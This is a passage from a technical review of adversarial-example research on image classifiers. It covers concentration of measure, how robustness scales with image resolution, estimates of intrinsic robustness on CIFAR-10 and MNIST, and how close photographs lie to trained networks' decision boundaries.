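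An empty guarantee is not evidence of robustness. Robustness at an MSE of 10⁻⁴ requires a rate of only about 0.0003. These classes exceed that rate by a factor of thousands, yet networks trained on them are still easy to fool. Knowing the separation between the full class distributions would settle whether robust classifiers exist, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to assess for real images.

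### Enlarging images by copying pixels

If U can grow with the dimension, larger images need not be more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues prove this for an artificial case in which they enlarge the 28×28 digits of MNIST by replacing every pixel with a b×b block of identical pixels. Their theorem states that every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to changes of Euclidean length ε with probability at least p if and only if every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of length bε with probability at least p.

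Each direction of the proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other.

- Take any classifier for enlarged digits. We can use it on a small digit by enlarging the digit first. A change of length ε to the small digit becomes a change of length bε, because every changed value now occurs b² times. Since every classifier for small digits is vulnerable to changes of length ε, the classifier for enlarged digits must be vulnerable to changes of length bε.
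- Take any classifier for small digits. We can use it on an enlarged digit by replacing each block with its average. A change of length bε shrinks to at most ε, so whenever such a change fools the combined classifier, a change of at most ε fools the classifier for small digits.

The number of coordinates and the squared length of the change both grow by a factor of b², so the MSE at the fundamental limit stays the same. The ratio of the change's length to the typical distance between two random images also stays the same. Extra dimensions that only repeat the same information therefore do not make a task more vulnerable.

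In experiments, ordinary networks nevertheless became much easier to fool as the digits grew. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the theorem rules out a change in the limit itself. Adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts for the limit. The Euclidean change needed to fool them doubled when the images grew from 28×28 to 56×56 pixels, and doubled again at 112×112. The researchers suspect that these networks are close to the limit, but matching its scaling does not prove this.

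Shafahi and colleagues also compared tasks of nearly equal dimension. The enlarged 56×56 digits have 3,136 coordinates and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers explain this by the greater variety of the photographs, which spread over more of the cube and so have a smaller U. The comparison shows that dimension alone cannot account for the difference, but it does not isolate the effect of U, because photographs are also harder to classify correctly than digits.

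### Larger images with real detail

A photograph at higher resolution contains finer detail, which copying the pixels of a smaller image can't add. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore started from large photographs and reduced them to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400 pixels, so that only the resolution differed. With three colour values per pixel, the number of coordinates rises from 12,288 to 480,000.

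For each dataset and resolution, they trained four types of network in four ways, making 192 networks in all: normally, with adversarial training, and with two defences that process an image before classifying it, one using JPEG compression and the other using a neural network to remove noise. An untargeted attack then moved each correctly labelled image in small steps until its label changed. The researchers recorded the MSE that was enough to change the labels of 90% of these images.

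The table gives this MSE for the most robust network at each resolution, together with the corresponding Euclidean distance, √(n × MSE).

| Dataset and measure | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, MSE | 0.00067 | 0.00010 | 0.000074 | 0.000043 |
| VegSeed, Euclidean distance | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, MSE | 0.00032 | 0.00015 | 0.000087 | 0.000057 |
| Food-30, Euclidean distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
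| ResynthDB, MSE | 0.000071 | 0.000038 | 0.0000065 | 0.0000031 |
| ResynthDB, Euclidean distance | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Two random points, Euclidean distance | 45 | 91 | 181 | 283 |

From the smallest to the largest images, the MSE fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and 23 for ResynthDB. Less robust networks showed the same trend on Food-30 and ResynthDB, where all 32 combinations of network and training method needed a smaller MSE at 400×400 than at 64×64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the dimension increases.

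The same results show the opposite trend in Euclidean distance, which rose by a factor of 1.3 for ResynthDB, 1.6 for VegSeed and 2.6 for Food-30. An attacker with a fixed Euclidean budget would therefore fool fewer of the most robust networks at 400×400 than at 64×64.

So "easier" means that the attacker can change each coordinate by less. For VegSeed, the root mean square change per coordinate fell from 6.6 to 1.7 steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. The change per coordinate is probably closer to what a viewer would notice than the total length of the change, which increases simply because a larger image has more coordinates. The change also shrank as a share of the distance between two random points, from 6.3% to 1.6%.

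The measured changes for all three datasets lie between two simple predictions. If classes were spread evenly over the cube, the Euclidean distance needed would stay at about one unit and the MSE would fall 39-fold, in proportion to 1/n. If larger images only repeated pixels and the networks operated at the fundamental limit, the Euclidean distance would rise 6.25-fold and the MSE would stay the same.

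The Euclidean distances also provide evidence of localization, without relying on boxes. For about 10% of the correctly labelled Food-30 images at 400×400, the attack found no adversarial example within 5.2 units. If it missed none, the cube theorem implies that some classes have a U of at least about 10³⁷.

The fall in MSE cannot come from a fundamental limit that tightens with resolution. A classifier for 256×256 images could average blocks of 4×4 pixels and pass the result to a network trained on 64×64 images. Averaging never increases the MSE of a change, as in the proof for enlarged digits, so this classifier would be at least as robust in MSE as the smaller network. On VegSeed, the best 64×64 network withstood about nine times the MSE that the best 256×256 network did, so averaging first should give a much more robust classifier for the larger images. (The researchers reduced their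 photographs by a slightly different method, so the exact factor could differ.)

This robustness would come with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Networks for smaller images generally made more mistakes on them, so some of the fine detail that makes networks for larger images vulnerable also makes them more accurate.

One of the four network types, built on the pretrained image model CLIP, resizes every image to 224×224 before processing it, so its core always receives the same number of inputs. The MSE needed to fool the normally trained version still fell by a factor of between 6.5 and 26 from the smallest to the largest images, so the effect does not require a larger network input. The detail in the photographs and the attacker's freedom to alter it both changed with image size, and the experiment does not separate the two.

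## Estimates of concentration in image datasets

The argument from small error rates applies to photographs only if their distribution is concentrated, and nobody knows the density of that distribution. A distribution can fill almost none of the cube and still be strongly concentrated, so we cannot tell from the tiny volume of the classes whether the distribution of photographs is concentrated. A group at the University of Virginia therefore looked for a way to estimate concentration from the images.

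### Searching for a set that grows slowly

Let p be an error rate and ε the size of the permitted change. Define h(p, ε) as the smallest probability that the ε-expansion of a set can have if the set has a probability of at least p. (For p = 1/2, this is 1 minus the concentration function.) A classifier's adversarial risk is the share of inputs that lie within ε of an error. If the classifier has an error rate of p, its error region has probability p, so its adversarial risk is at least h(p, ε).

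No better bound is possible, because for every set, some classifier mislabels exactly the points in it. The intrinsic robustness for classifiers with an error rate of at least p is therefore 1 − h(p, ε).

Nobody can check every subset of the cube, but any single set gives an upper bound on h. If a set has probability 5% and its ε-expansion has probability 7%, then h(5%, ε) is at most 7%, so concentration alone cannot force more than 7% of inputs to be vulnerable at a 5% error rate. A search can therefore show that concentration forces little vulnerability, but not that it forces much, because the search may have missed a set that grows more slowly.

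The search also does not measure how vulnerable trained networks are, since their error regions may be very different from the set it finds. The bound relies on a classifier that is correct everywhere outside that set, which exists mathematically but may be impossible to train.

A careless search over a sample of images would give the wrong answer, because it could choose a set made of tiny balls around 5% of the sampled images. If no other sampled image is within ε of these balls, the set seems not to grow when expanded by ε. But new images almost never fall into such small balls, so the set's true probability is close to zero instead of 5%.

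### Boxes and balls

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* by searching only among simple sets. When distance is measured by the largest single change (L∞), each set is everything outside T boxes. For Euclidean distance, each set is a union of T balls. They prove that the estimate converges to the true h as T grows, provided the number of images grows at least as fast as T⁴. The expansions must be simple too, because the sample has to give roughly the right probability for both a set and its expansion. When they tried sets defined by neural networks, the results on training images did not carry over to new ones.

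The guarantee means little for datasets of realistic size. Taking the constants in the proof at face value, an accuracy of 5 percentage points with 40 boxes and 3,072 coordinates would require hundreds of billions of images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000. But the bound does not need this guarantee. The researchers measured each set on test images that the search had not used, and such a measurement limits h from above however they found the set, apart from sampling error. (They did use the test images to choose T, which may make the results slightly too low.)

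The search for L∞ works as follows:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour and keep a share of them, starting with the most tightly packed.
2. Divide these images into T clusters and draw a box around each cluster.
3. Widen every box by ε on all sides. The candidate error region is everything outside the widened boxes.
4. Images inside the original boxes are at least ε away from this region, so count only the images outside the original boxes as vulnerable.
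5. Repeat with different shares, and keep the region with the lowest adversarial risk that still contains a share p of the images.

On CIFAR-10, this gave a region that contains 5.9% of the test images, and 18.1% when expanded by the permitted change of 8/255 (about 0.031) per coordinate.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also compared their regions with networks that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of images without an attack and 53.0% under attack. The search found a region that contains 14.2% of images and only 29.2% when expanded to include the images within the attack's range. Concentration therefore leaves at least 23.8 percentage points of the network's error under attack unexplained.

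On MNIST, with a permitted change of 0.3, the network failed on 10.7% of images, and the region found by the search grew from 1.35% to 8.3%. The paper concludes that this network is close to the intrinsic limit. The search cannot support that conclusion, because it shows only that the lowest possible adversarial risk is at most 8.3%. A later search found a region that grows from 1.25% to 1.75%, so the network was far from the limit.

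For Euclidean distance, the algorithm adds one ball at a time, each centred on a training image, and always picks the ball whose expansion takes in the fewest extra images. On CIFAR-10, expanding the resulting region by a distance of 0.49 increases its share of images from 5.14% to 5.83%. On MNIST, expanding the region by 4.74 increases its share from 1.07% to 10.1%. The half-space that Gilmer and colleagues proposed for MNIST grows to 23.4% at the same distance.

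### Half-spaces

Half-spaces did much better for L∞. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searches among sets of the form w·x + b ≤ 0, where w has one weight per coordinate and b is a number. The L∞ distance from an outside point to such a set is w·x + b divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The set therefore grows slowly if w·x varies widely between images compared with this sum.

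The algorithm takes the principal components of the images as candidates for w. It also raises the entries of each component to various powers, which changes how concentrated the weight is on a few coordinates. For each candidate, it chooses b so that the half-space contains a fraction p of the images, and it keeps the half-space with the smallest expansion.

Prescott and colleagues tested estimates of concentration on artificial data for which they could calculate the true value. They extended the Gaussian isoperimetric theorem to L∞ and to correlated coordinates. For independent coordinates with variance 1, the formula remains F(F⁻¹(p) + ε), where F is the normal distribution function, and a half-space defined by a single coordinate attains it. For 784 coordinates, p = 5% and ε = 1, the true value is 25.95%. The estimate was 26.4% with half-spaces and 89.8% with boxes.

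The table gives the share of test images in each region before and after its expansion.

| Dataset | Permitted change | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% → 3.64% | 1.22% → 1.35% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.2 | 6.00% → 14.82% | 5.34% → 6.82% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 8.83% → 10.17% | 5.23% → 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
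| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the estimate of intrinsic robustness rose from 81.9% to 93.7%. A classifier that is wrong on 5.2% of images cannot be robust on more than 94.8%, so the true limit lies between about 93.7% and 94.8%.

A simple example suggests why the growth is so small. Suppose a classifier errs only on images where one coordinate is unusually high, and that this coordinate is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.25. A change of 8/255 is then an eighth of a standard deviation, which raises the share from 5% to 6.4%.

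Such an estimate can be wrong because the best set is not a half-space, because the algorithm did not find the best half-space, or because the sample is unrepresentative. The first two errors can only make h look too large. Sampling error can make h look too large or too small, but with 30,000 test images it is only a fraction of a percentage point. If an estimate is wrong by more than that, the true h is smaller, and concentration forces even less vulnerability than the estimate suggests.

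### A limit from generated images

*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* gives a theorem that sets an upper limit on intrinsic robustness, whereas a search gives a lower limit. If a classifier has an error rate of p on every class, its adversarial risk is at least about F(F⁻¹(p) + ε/L), where L is the largest factor by which the generator stretches small steps in latent space.

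The researchers trained classifiers on generated images from ten ImageNet classes, reduced to 32×32 pixels. The table compares the limit for an error rate of 15% with the performance of the best of these classifiers, which had adversarial training.

| Euclidean change | Estimated upper limit | Best trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| 2.0 | 81.8% | 49.1% |
| 3.0 | 80.0% | 27.8% |

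The error rate alone lowers the limit to 85%, and concentration lowers it by only another 5 points at a distance of 3.0. On generated MNIST digits, the limit at that distance is 97.2%, while the best classifier reached 58.9%.

The researchers had to estimate L, so these figures are not proven limits. They compared each of 1,000 random latent vectors with 2,000 random neighbours and recorded the greatest stretch. Random neighbours will usually miss the direction in which the generator stretches most, and the paper acknowledges that the estimate is too low. A larger L would move the limits closer to 85% and widen the gap between them and the trained classifiers.

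With a separate generator for each digit, the estimated L was between about 8 and 10 for most digits, but a single generator for all the digits had an L of 27. With that value, the earlier theorem of Fawzi and colleagues gives no useful limit at distances below 3.0.

The paper also estimates a lower limit on intrinsic robustness by attacking the classifiers with generated images only. Any classifier's robustness to such attacks is a lower limit because another classifier could make the same errors on generated images and be right everywhere else. This in-distribution robustness was much higher than ordinary robustness, and close to the upper limit for the ImageNet classes. The evidence falls short of proof because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. It also applies only to images that the generators can produce.

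### Errors on ambiguous images

The search for slow-growing sets ignores the labels. Suppose the inputs of two classes form two Gaussian clouds, with the true boundary halfway between them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves that the slowest-growing set of a given small probability is a half-space at the far end of one cloud. All the points there clearly belong to one class, so a trained classifier would rarely misclassify them. It is more likely to err near the boundary, where an error region may grow faster.

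They therefore search only among sets of ambiguous images. To measure ambiguity, they use CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The label uncertainty of an image is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

Label uncertainty runs from 0, where everyone agrees with an image's official label, to 2, where everyone agrees on a different one. An image officially labelled "cat" scores 0.8 if 60% of people see a cat and 40% see a dog. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1. The average score was 0.17 to 0.23 for the images that the leading adversarially trained networks misclassified, and less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

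Zhang and Evans then required the error region to have an average score of at least 0.17. An extra condition can only raise the smallest possible expansion, which raises the forced risk and lowers the estimated limit on robustness. For an error rate of 8% and a permitted change of 8/255, the estimate fell from 90% to 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%. At an error rate of about 5%, the estimate fell less, from 92.4% to 91.0%.

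The 82% estimate also comes from a heuristic search, here over unions of cubes, so it shows only that the limit is *at least* about 82%, although the paper describes this figure as roughly the most robustness one can hope for. The search missed better sets even without the label condition. At an error rate of about 5%, it gave 92.4%, while half-spaces had given 93.7%. The true limit for ambiguous error regions could therefore be well above 82%.

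With this condition, the result also no longer describes what the geometry of images implies for every classifier. The threshold of 0.17 comes from the errors of existing networks, so the result may not hold for a future network with a different pattern of errors.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that the most ambiguous images explain little of the vulnerability. One adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy (the share of images it labeled correctly under attack) of 59.5%. When the researchers let it abstain on the 2% of images with the highest label uncertainty, its robust accuracy on the rest was only 60.4%.

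### Compared with trained networks

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended networks, all tested with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of several attacks. In late 2020, the best robust accuracy it listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 65.9%. A copy of the ranking from about 2024, in *Initial Query* on Nicholas Carlini's website, has a network from 2023 in first place, with 71.1%. Newer networks have probably done better.

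| CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8/255 | Error rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that errs only in the half-space | 5.2% | 93.7% |
| Classifier that errs only in the set of ambiguous images | 8% | 82% |
| Madry and colleagues' network | 12.9% | 44.0% |
| Best network in late 2020 | 8.9% | 65.9% |
| Leading network from 2023 | 6.7% | 71.1% |

The first two classifiers are mathematical constructions, and the other three are trained networks. The 2023 network gets 6.7% of images wrong without an attack and 28.9% wrong under attack, so the attack adds 22.2 points. The half-space grows by 1.1 points from a starting share of 5.2%, and we estimate it would grow by about 1.3 points from 6.7%. Concentration can therefore force at most about 1.3 of the 22.2 points, which leaves more than nine tenths of the added failures unexplained. Even if we accept the condition on ambiguous images,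 at least 11 points remain unexplained.

Even if a newer network reached a robust accuracy of 80% with the same error rate, it would still be about 12 points below what the half-space shows to be possible. AutoAttack may also miss some adversarial examples, in which case the networks are less robust than their scores indicate and the gap is wider.

The result is similar for Euclidean distance. The best network in late 2020 had an error rate of 5.3% and a robust accuracy of 80.5% at a distance of 0.5, so the attack raised the error rate by 14.2 points. The union of balls with nearly the same error rate grows by 0.7 points at a distance of 0.49.

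These estimates, like the theorem they test, describe untargeted attacks, but they also put an upper limit on the vulnerability to targeted attacks that a small error rate guarantees. Every successful targeted attack causes an error, so the classifier that errs only in the half-space is vulnerable to a targeted attack on at most 6.3% of CIFAR-10 images, whichever label the attacker chooses.

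## Natural examples far from every boundary

The cube theorem describes typical points of the cube, which photographs are not. If they all lie deep inside their class regions, as Shamir and colleagues suppose in their third objection, the theorem is still true but irrelevant to photographs.

### A classifier with safe photographs

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish photographs of snow from photographs taken at night. Every snow photograph has a mean brightness of at least 0.8, and every night photograph has a mean brightness of at most 0.2. The classifier labels an image "snow" if its mean brightness exceeds 1/2 and "night" otherwise. It labels every photograph correctly, and each class region fills half of the cube.

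The shortest way to change the mean brightness by t is to change every coordinate by t, which moves the point a Euclidean distance of t√n. A point with mean brightness m therefore lies |m − 1/2|·√n from the boundary. The mean brightness of a uniformly random point has a standard deviation of √(1/(12n)), so the √n cancels and the root mean square distance to the boundary is √(1/12), or about 0.29, for every n. For a photograph with mean brightness 0.8, the distance is 0.3√n.

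| Coordinates n | Random point to boundary | Photograph to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 3.0 |
| 3,072 | 0.29 | 16.6 |
| 150,528 | 0.29 | 116 |

The photograph's distance is always 73% of the typical distance between two random points. An attacker has to darken the picture so much that anyone would notice.

This example does not contradict the theorem. An isoperimetric inequality limits the total volume of the points that lie far from a set, but not which points they are. At a distance of 16.6 in 3,072 dimensions, the bound for the cube allows exceptions with a total volume of up to about 10⁻³⁷⁹. The images with a mean brightness of 0.8 or more have a volume of less than 10⁻⁸²⁰, so they can all be exceptions. No sharper inequality could rule out such exceptions, because it would also have to hold for this half of the cube, and the snow photographs are far from that half.

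The density bound U is meant to prevent a class from lying entirely among the exceptions, since such a class must have a U of at least about 10³⁷⁹. The objection therefore holds only if classes are strongly localized, and the boxes around the seed photographs suggest that real classes are. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' extension to chosen labels keeps the density bound, so it has the same gap.

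If we measure sets by the distribution of photographs instead of by volume, photographs are typical by definition. The argument from small error rates measures sets this way, but it guarantees nothing about the brightness classifier, which makes no errors on photographs. The generator model of Fawzi and colleagues also makes natural images typical, but it can't guarantee small adversarial changes because snow and night photographs are too far apart.

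### Where trained networks put their boundaries

Photographs are close to the boundaries of trained networks. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained one small network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For every correctly labelled test image, they calculated the direction in which the network's loss rises fastest and tried 256 distances along it, up to 5. This changed the network's label for 70% to 99.8% of the images, depending on the pair.

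The mean length of the smallest successful change ranged from 0.35 for cats and dogs to 1.47 for cars and horses. The average over all pairs was 0.96, or 4% of the typical distance between two random points. The distance from a snow photograph of the same size to the brightness classifier's boundary is 17 times that average.

These mean distances leave out the images on which the search failed, and some of those could be much farther from a boundary. For the other images, the measured distances may be too large, because an attack can miss the shortest change, so better attacks can only strengthen the evidence that photographs lie near boundaries. To reduce this error, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ran several attacks and kept the shortest change found for each image. Their combination matched or improved on AutoAttack in Euclidean distance on 12 of 13 defended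 networks.

The gap is even wider for larger images. At 400×400 pixels, a snow photograph is 208 units from the brightness classifier's boundary. This is about 40 times the distance that was enough to fool the most robust network of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues on most food photographs.

A boundary could be close in one unusual direction and far in all others. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They searched for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one perpendicular to the first direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance in random directions within the space spanned by these directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, with most of the growth in the first few. For an ordinarily trained network, even the change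 needed to reach the boundary in the 50th direction was hard to see.

The boundary is therefore close throughout a slice of 50 dimensions, although the cube has 3,072. The results for random directions are somewhat selective, because the researchers counted only boundary points inside the cube. For the ordinarily trained network, at least 40% of the sampled directions had such a point.

A network can classify an image with high confidence even when the image is close to a boundary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that standard networks often give correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images a confidence of 95% or more, while robust networks give them only 60% to 70%. Yet the boundaries of adversarially trained networks are farther from the images.

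These measurements show that the situation Shamir and colleagues describe does not arise in ordinary networks, but they do not make concentration of measure an adequate explanation of adversarial examples. The cube theorem would also allow a network with boundaries as distant as those of the brightness classifier, so it does not explain why training puts boundaries so close to photographs. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance much more than the architecture or the accuracy on test images did, so the answer probably depends on how networks learn.

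### Noise around one image

The strongest attempt to repair the argument applies concentration to noisy copies of a single image. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start with a correctly labelled image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. They assume that the noise does not change the true label, so they count any other label as an error.

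Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at a distance d from the original image.

1. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry a copy across it.
2. This part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the direction of the boundary.
3. A noisy copy therefore crosses the boundary with probability μ = 1 − F(d/σ), where F is the normal distribution function.

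Solving for the distance gives

d = σ · F⁻¹(1 − μ).

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance d to the boundary is 0.23. This distance does not depend on the number of coordinates n, but the length of the noise does, at about σ√n. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original, closer than the boundary. With 3,072 coordinates, it is 5.54 away, 24 times as far as the boundary. A network that rarely fails under heavy noise can therefore still misclassify an image very close to the original.

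The Gaussian isoperimetric theorem guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within this same distance of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary.

Ford and colleagues tested this bound with 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, using five networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error they found was close to the largest distance that the bound allows. The error rate therefore explains nearly all of the vulnerability of noisy images. But the search among half-spaces showed that concentration could force only a small part of the errors that attacks add on CIFAR-10 photographs.

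The bound also implies that robustness requires a very low error rate on noisy copies. When σ is 0.1, a network must fail on fewer than 3 in 10 million copies for half of all copies to be at least 0.5 from an error.

### From the noisy copies to the original

The isoperimetric theorem describes typical noisy copies of an image. The original image lies at the centre of the noise and is not a typical copy, so the natural-examples objection applies again on a smaller scale.

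Suppose that σ is 0.1, n is 3,072 and the error region consists of every point more than 5.71 from the original. About 1% of the noisy copies are then errors. A typical copy is 5.54 from the original, so it is only about 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires. But the original is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as it would be if the boundary were flat and the error rate were the same.

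To rule this out, Ford and colleagues assume that the boundary near the image is roughly flat. An upper limit on the distance needs only the weaker assumption that the error region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex region at distance d from the image lies entirely behind a flat boundary at distance d. It therefore contains no more of the noise than the half-space behind that boundary, so d is at most σ·F⁻¹(1 − μ).

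Even slight curvature can matter, because the noise extends in thousands of directions. If the boundary has an average curvature κ, we estimate that it departs from a flat one by about nσ²κ/2 where the noise reaches it. For σ = 0.1 and n = 3,072, this is about 15κ. The flat formula predicts a distance of 0.23, so it is accurate only if κ is well below 0.015, the curvature of a sphere with a radius of 66.

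A boundary can curve towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, and these curvatures can cancel. Paiton and colleagues found both kinds at every boundary point they examined, and also found that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter.

Ford and colleagues tested whether the boundaries of real networks are flat enough. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then attacked the original image to look for the nearest error. If the boundary is flat, that error should be 2.33σ away. Most results were close to this prediction for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted.

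The paper also gives figures for two individual images, using the rate at which noisy copies received one particular wrong label.

| | CIFAR-10 image | ImageNet panda |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Wrong label under noise | frog, 0.21% | miniature poodle, 0.1% |
| Typical length of the noise | 2.22 | 31.4 |
| Predicted distance to an error | 0.081 | 0.246 |
| Distance found by a targeted attack | 0.159 | 0.189 |

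The predictions are within a factor of two of the distances found, although the noise was at least 14 times as long as the successful changes. One CIFAR-10 figure seems to be a misprint, since an error rate of 0.21% gives a prediction of 0.115, while the printed prediction of 0.081 corresponds to a rate of 2.1%. An untargeted attack changed the panda's label to "indri" at a distance of only 0.024, so the rate of one wrong label does not show how far away the nearest boundary is.

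The assumption that the boundary is flat can also fail altogether. An adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small changes without becoming more accurate on noisy digits, and Ford and colleagues explain this by saying that its boundary isn't flat.

The noise argument answers the objection better than the cube theorem does, because we can check its conditions for each photograph. Its formula also correctly predicts that the brightness classifier has no adversarial example near a snow photograph, because with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 166 standard deviations away and noise practically never causes an error.

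But the argument assumes that networks make errors on noisy images and does not explain why they do. These errors are also hard to remove. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it reached an accuracy of 99.9% on the training images but only 77.5% on test images with the same noise. Explaining why boundaries are close to photographs therefore partly requires explaining why networks do not learn to ignore noise.

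### Networks that withstand random noise

Sutton and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which random noise causes almost no errors although a small chosen change does. They consider a flat boundary at a distance ε from an image and a random perturbation drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around it. The perturbation crosses the boundary with a probability of at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

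For 3,072 coordinates and a δ of ten times ε, this is 1 in 10 million. Testing an image with a few thousand random perturbations would almost certainly miss the boundary.

To compare this with real networks, they added 2,000 random perturbations to each image they could attack successfully. The perturbations were up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the attack. The table gives the share of images for which at least one perturbation changed the label. The first three rows are medians over several two-class tasks.

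| Dataset and network | Open to a small attack | Noise, 2 times | Noise, 5 times | Noise, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | | | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | | | 1.4% |

Noise was far less effective than the attacks, but more effective than the formula allows. For CIFAR-10 at ten times the attack length, a flat boundary at the measured distance would give 0.02% instead of the observed 40.6%. Curvature of the boundary could explain this, and so could the search along a single direction, which overestimates the distance. If a flat boundary were at about 60% of the measured distance, at least one of the 2,000 perturbations would cross it about half the time.

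These results agree with the flat-boundary formula of Ford and colleagues. Under that formula, noise that causes errors 1% of the time is about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary for a 32×32 colour image, and about 167 times as long for a 224×224 one. Noise only ten times as long as that distance should therefore rarely cause errors. Frequent errors under noise are evidence of a nearby boundary, but a photograph can withstand thousands of random perturbations and still be close to one.

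Sutton and colleagues also explain how typical natural examples could come to lie near a boundary. In their simplest model, each of two classes occupies a ball of radius 1, with a density at most A times the uniform one. The centres are 2ε apart, and the classifier separates the classes with a flat cut halfway between them. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat cut through its centre, so nearly all examples are about ε from the boundary. For ε = 0.1, A = 1 and n = 3,072,

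- the classifier mislabels at most 1 example in 10 million;
- a change of length 0.15 is enough to fool it on at least 98.9% of examples;
- a random perturbation of length 0.5 causes an error with a probability of at most 0.11%.

The gap between most examples and the boundary hides the vulnerability. In a variant of the model, each class fills half of a ball and the two flat faces touch, so there is no gap. Random perturbations of a fixed length then cause errors with a probability that does not go to zero as n grows.

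Natural examples lie near the boundary in this model only because it assumes that each class fills a ball and that the two balls overlap. If a class were localized within its ball, A would grow exponentially with n and the guarantee could vanish, as it does with U in the cube. The formula for random perturbations around a single image makes no assumption about the data, but it does assume that the boundary is nearby.

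Ford and colleagues found that training on noisy images moderately improved robustness to attacks, but Sutton and colleagues found that training with large noise on CIFAR-10 barely improved robustness and greatly reduced accuracy. The two groups used different networks and chose the noise differently, so the results do not show which of these differences explains the disagreement.

### Directions that leave the data

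If natural images lie on a thin, low-dimensional surface in the cube, a classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and still be wrong just beside it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) develops this idea using the surface's codimension, which is the number of dimensions of the whole space minus the number of dimensions of the surface. When the codimension is high, an attacker can leave the surface in many perpendicular directions. The training images provide little information about where the boundary should run in these directions, so the boundary could pass close to every training image without causing an error on any of them.

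They tested this on two concentric circles with radii of 1 and 3, where the classifier has to tell which circle a point is on. The best boundary is 1 unit from each circle. They then added coordinates that are zero for every example, which raised the codimension without changing the task. The robustness of ordinarily trained networks fell steadily, even though the training set had 1,000 points on each circle.

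Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the attacks' directions and found that nearly all were almost perpendicular to the circles. They take this as evidence that attacks exploit the codimension, but in a high-dimensional space a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to a circle. The table compares their results with the share we calculate for random directions.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° |
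|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

At codimension 1, the only perpendicular direction leads towards or away from the other circle, so the high share of attacks close to perpendicular just shows that they follow the shortest path between the classes. At codimension 500, attacks were close to perpendicular less often than random directions would be. The fall in robustness is therefore better evidence for the role of codimension than the angles are.

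For photographs, the best evidence comes from Fawzi and colleagues' experiments with image generators. Attacks succeeded with much smaller changes when the altered image did not have to be one the generator could produce.

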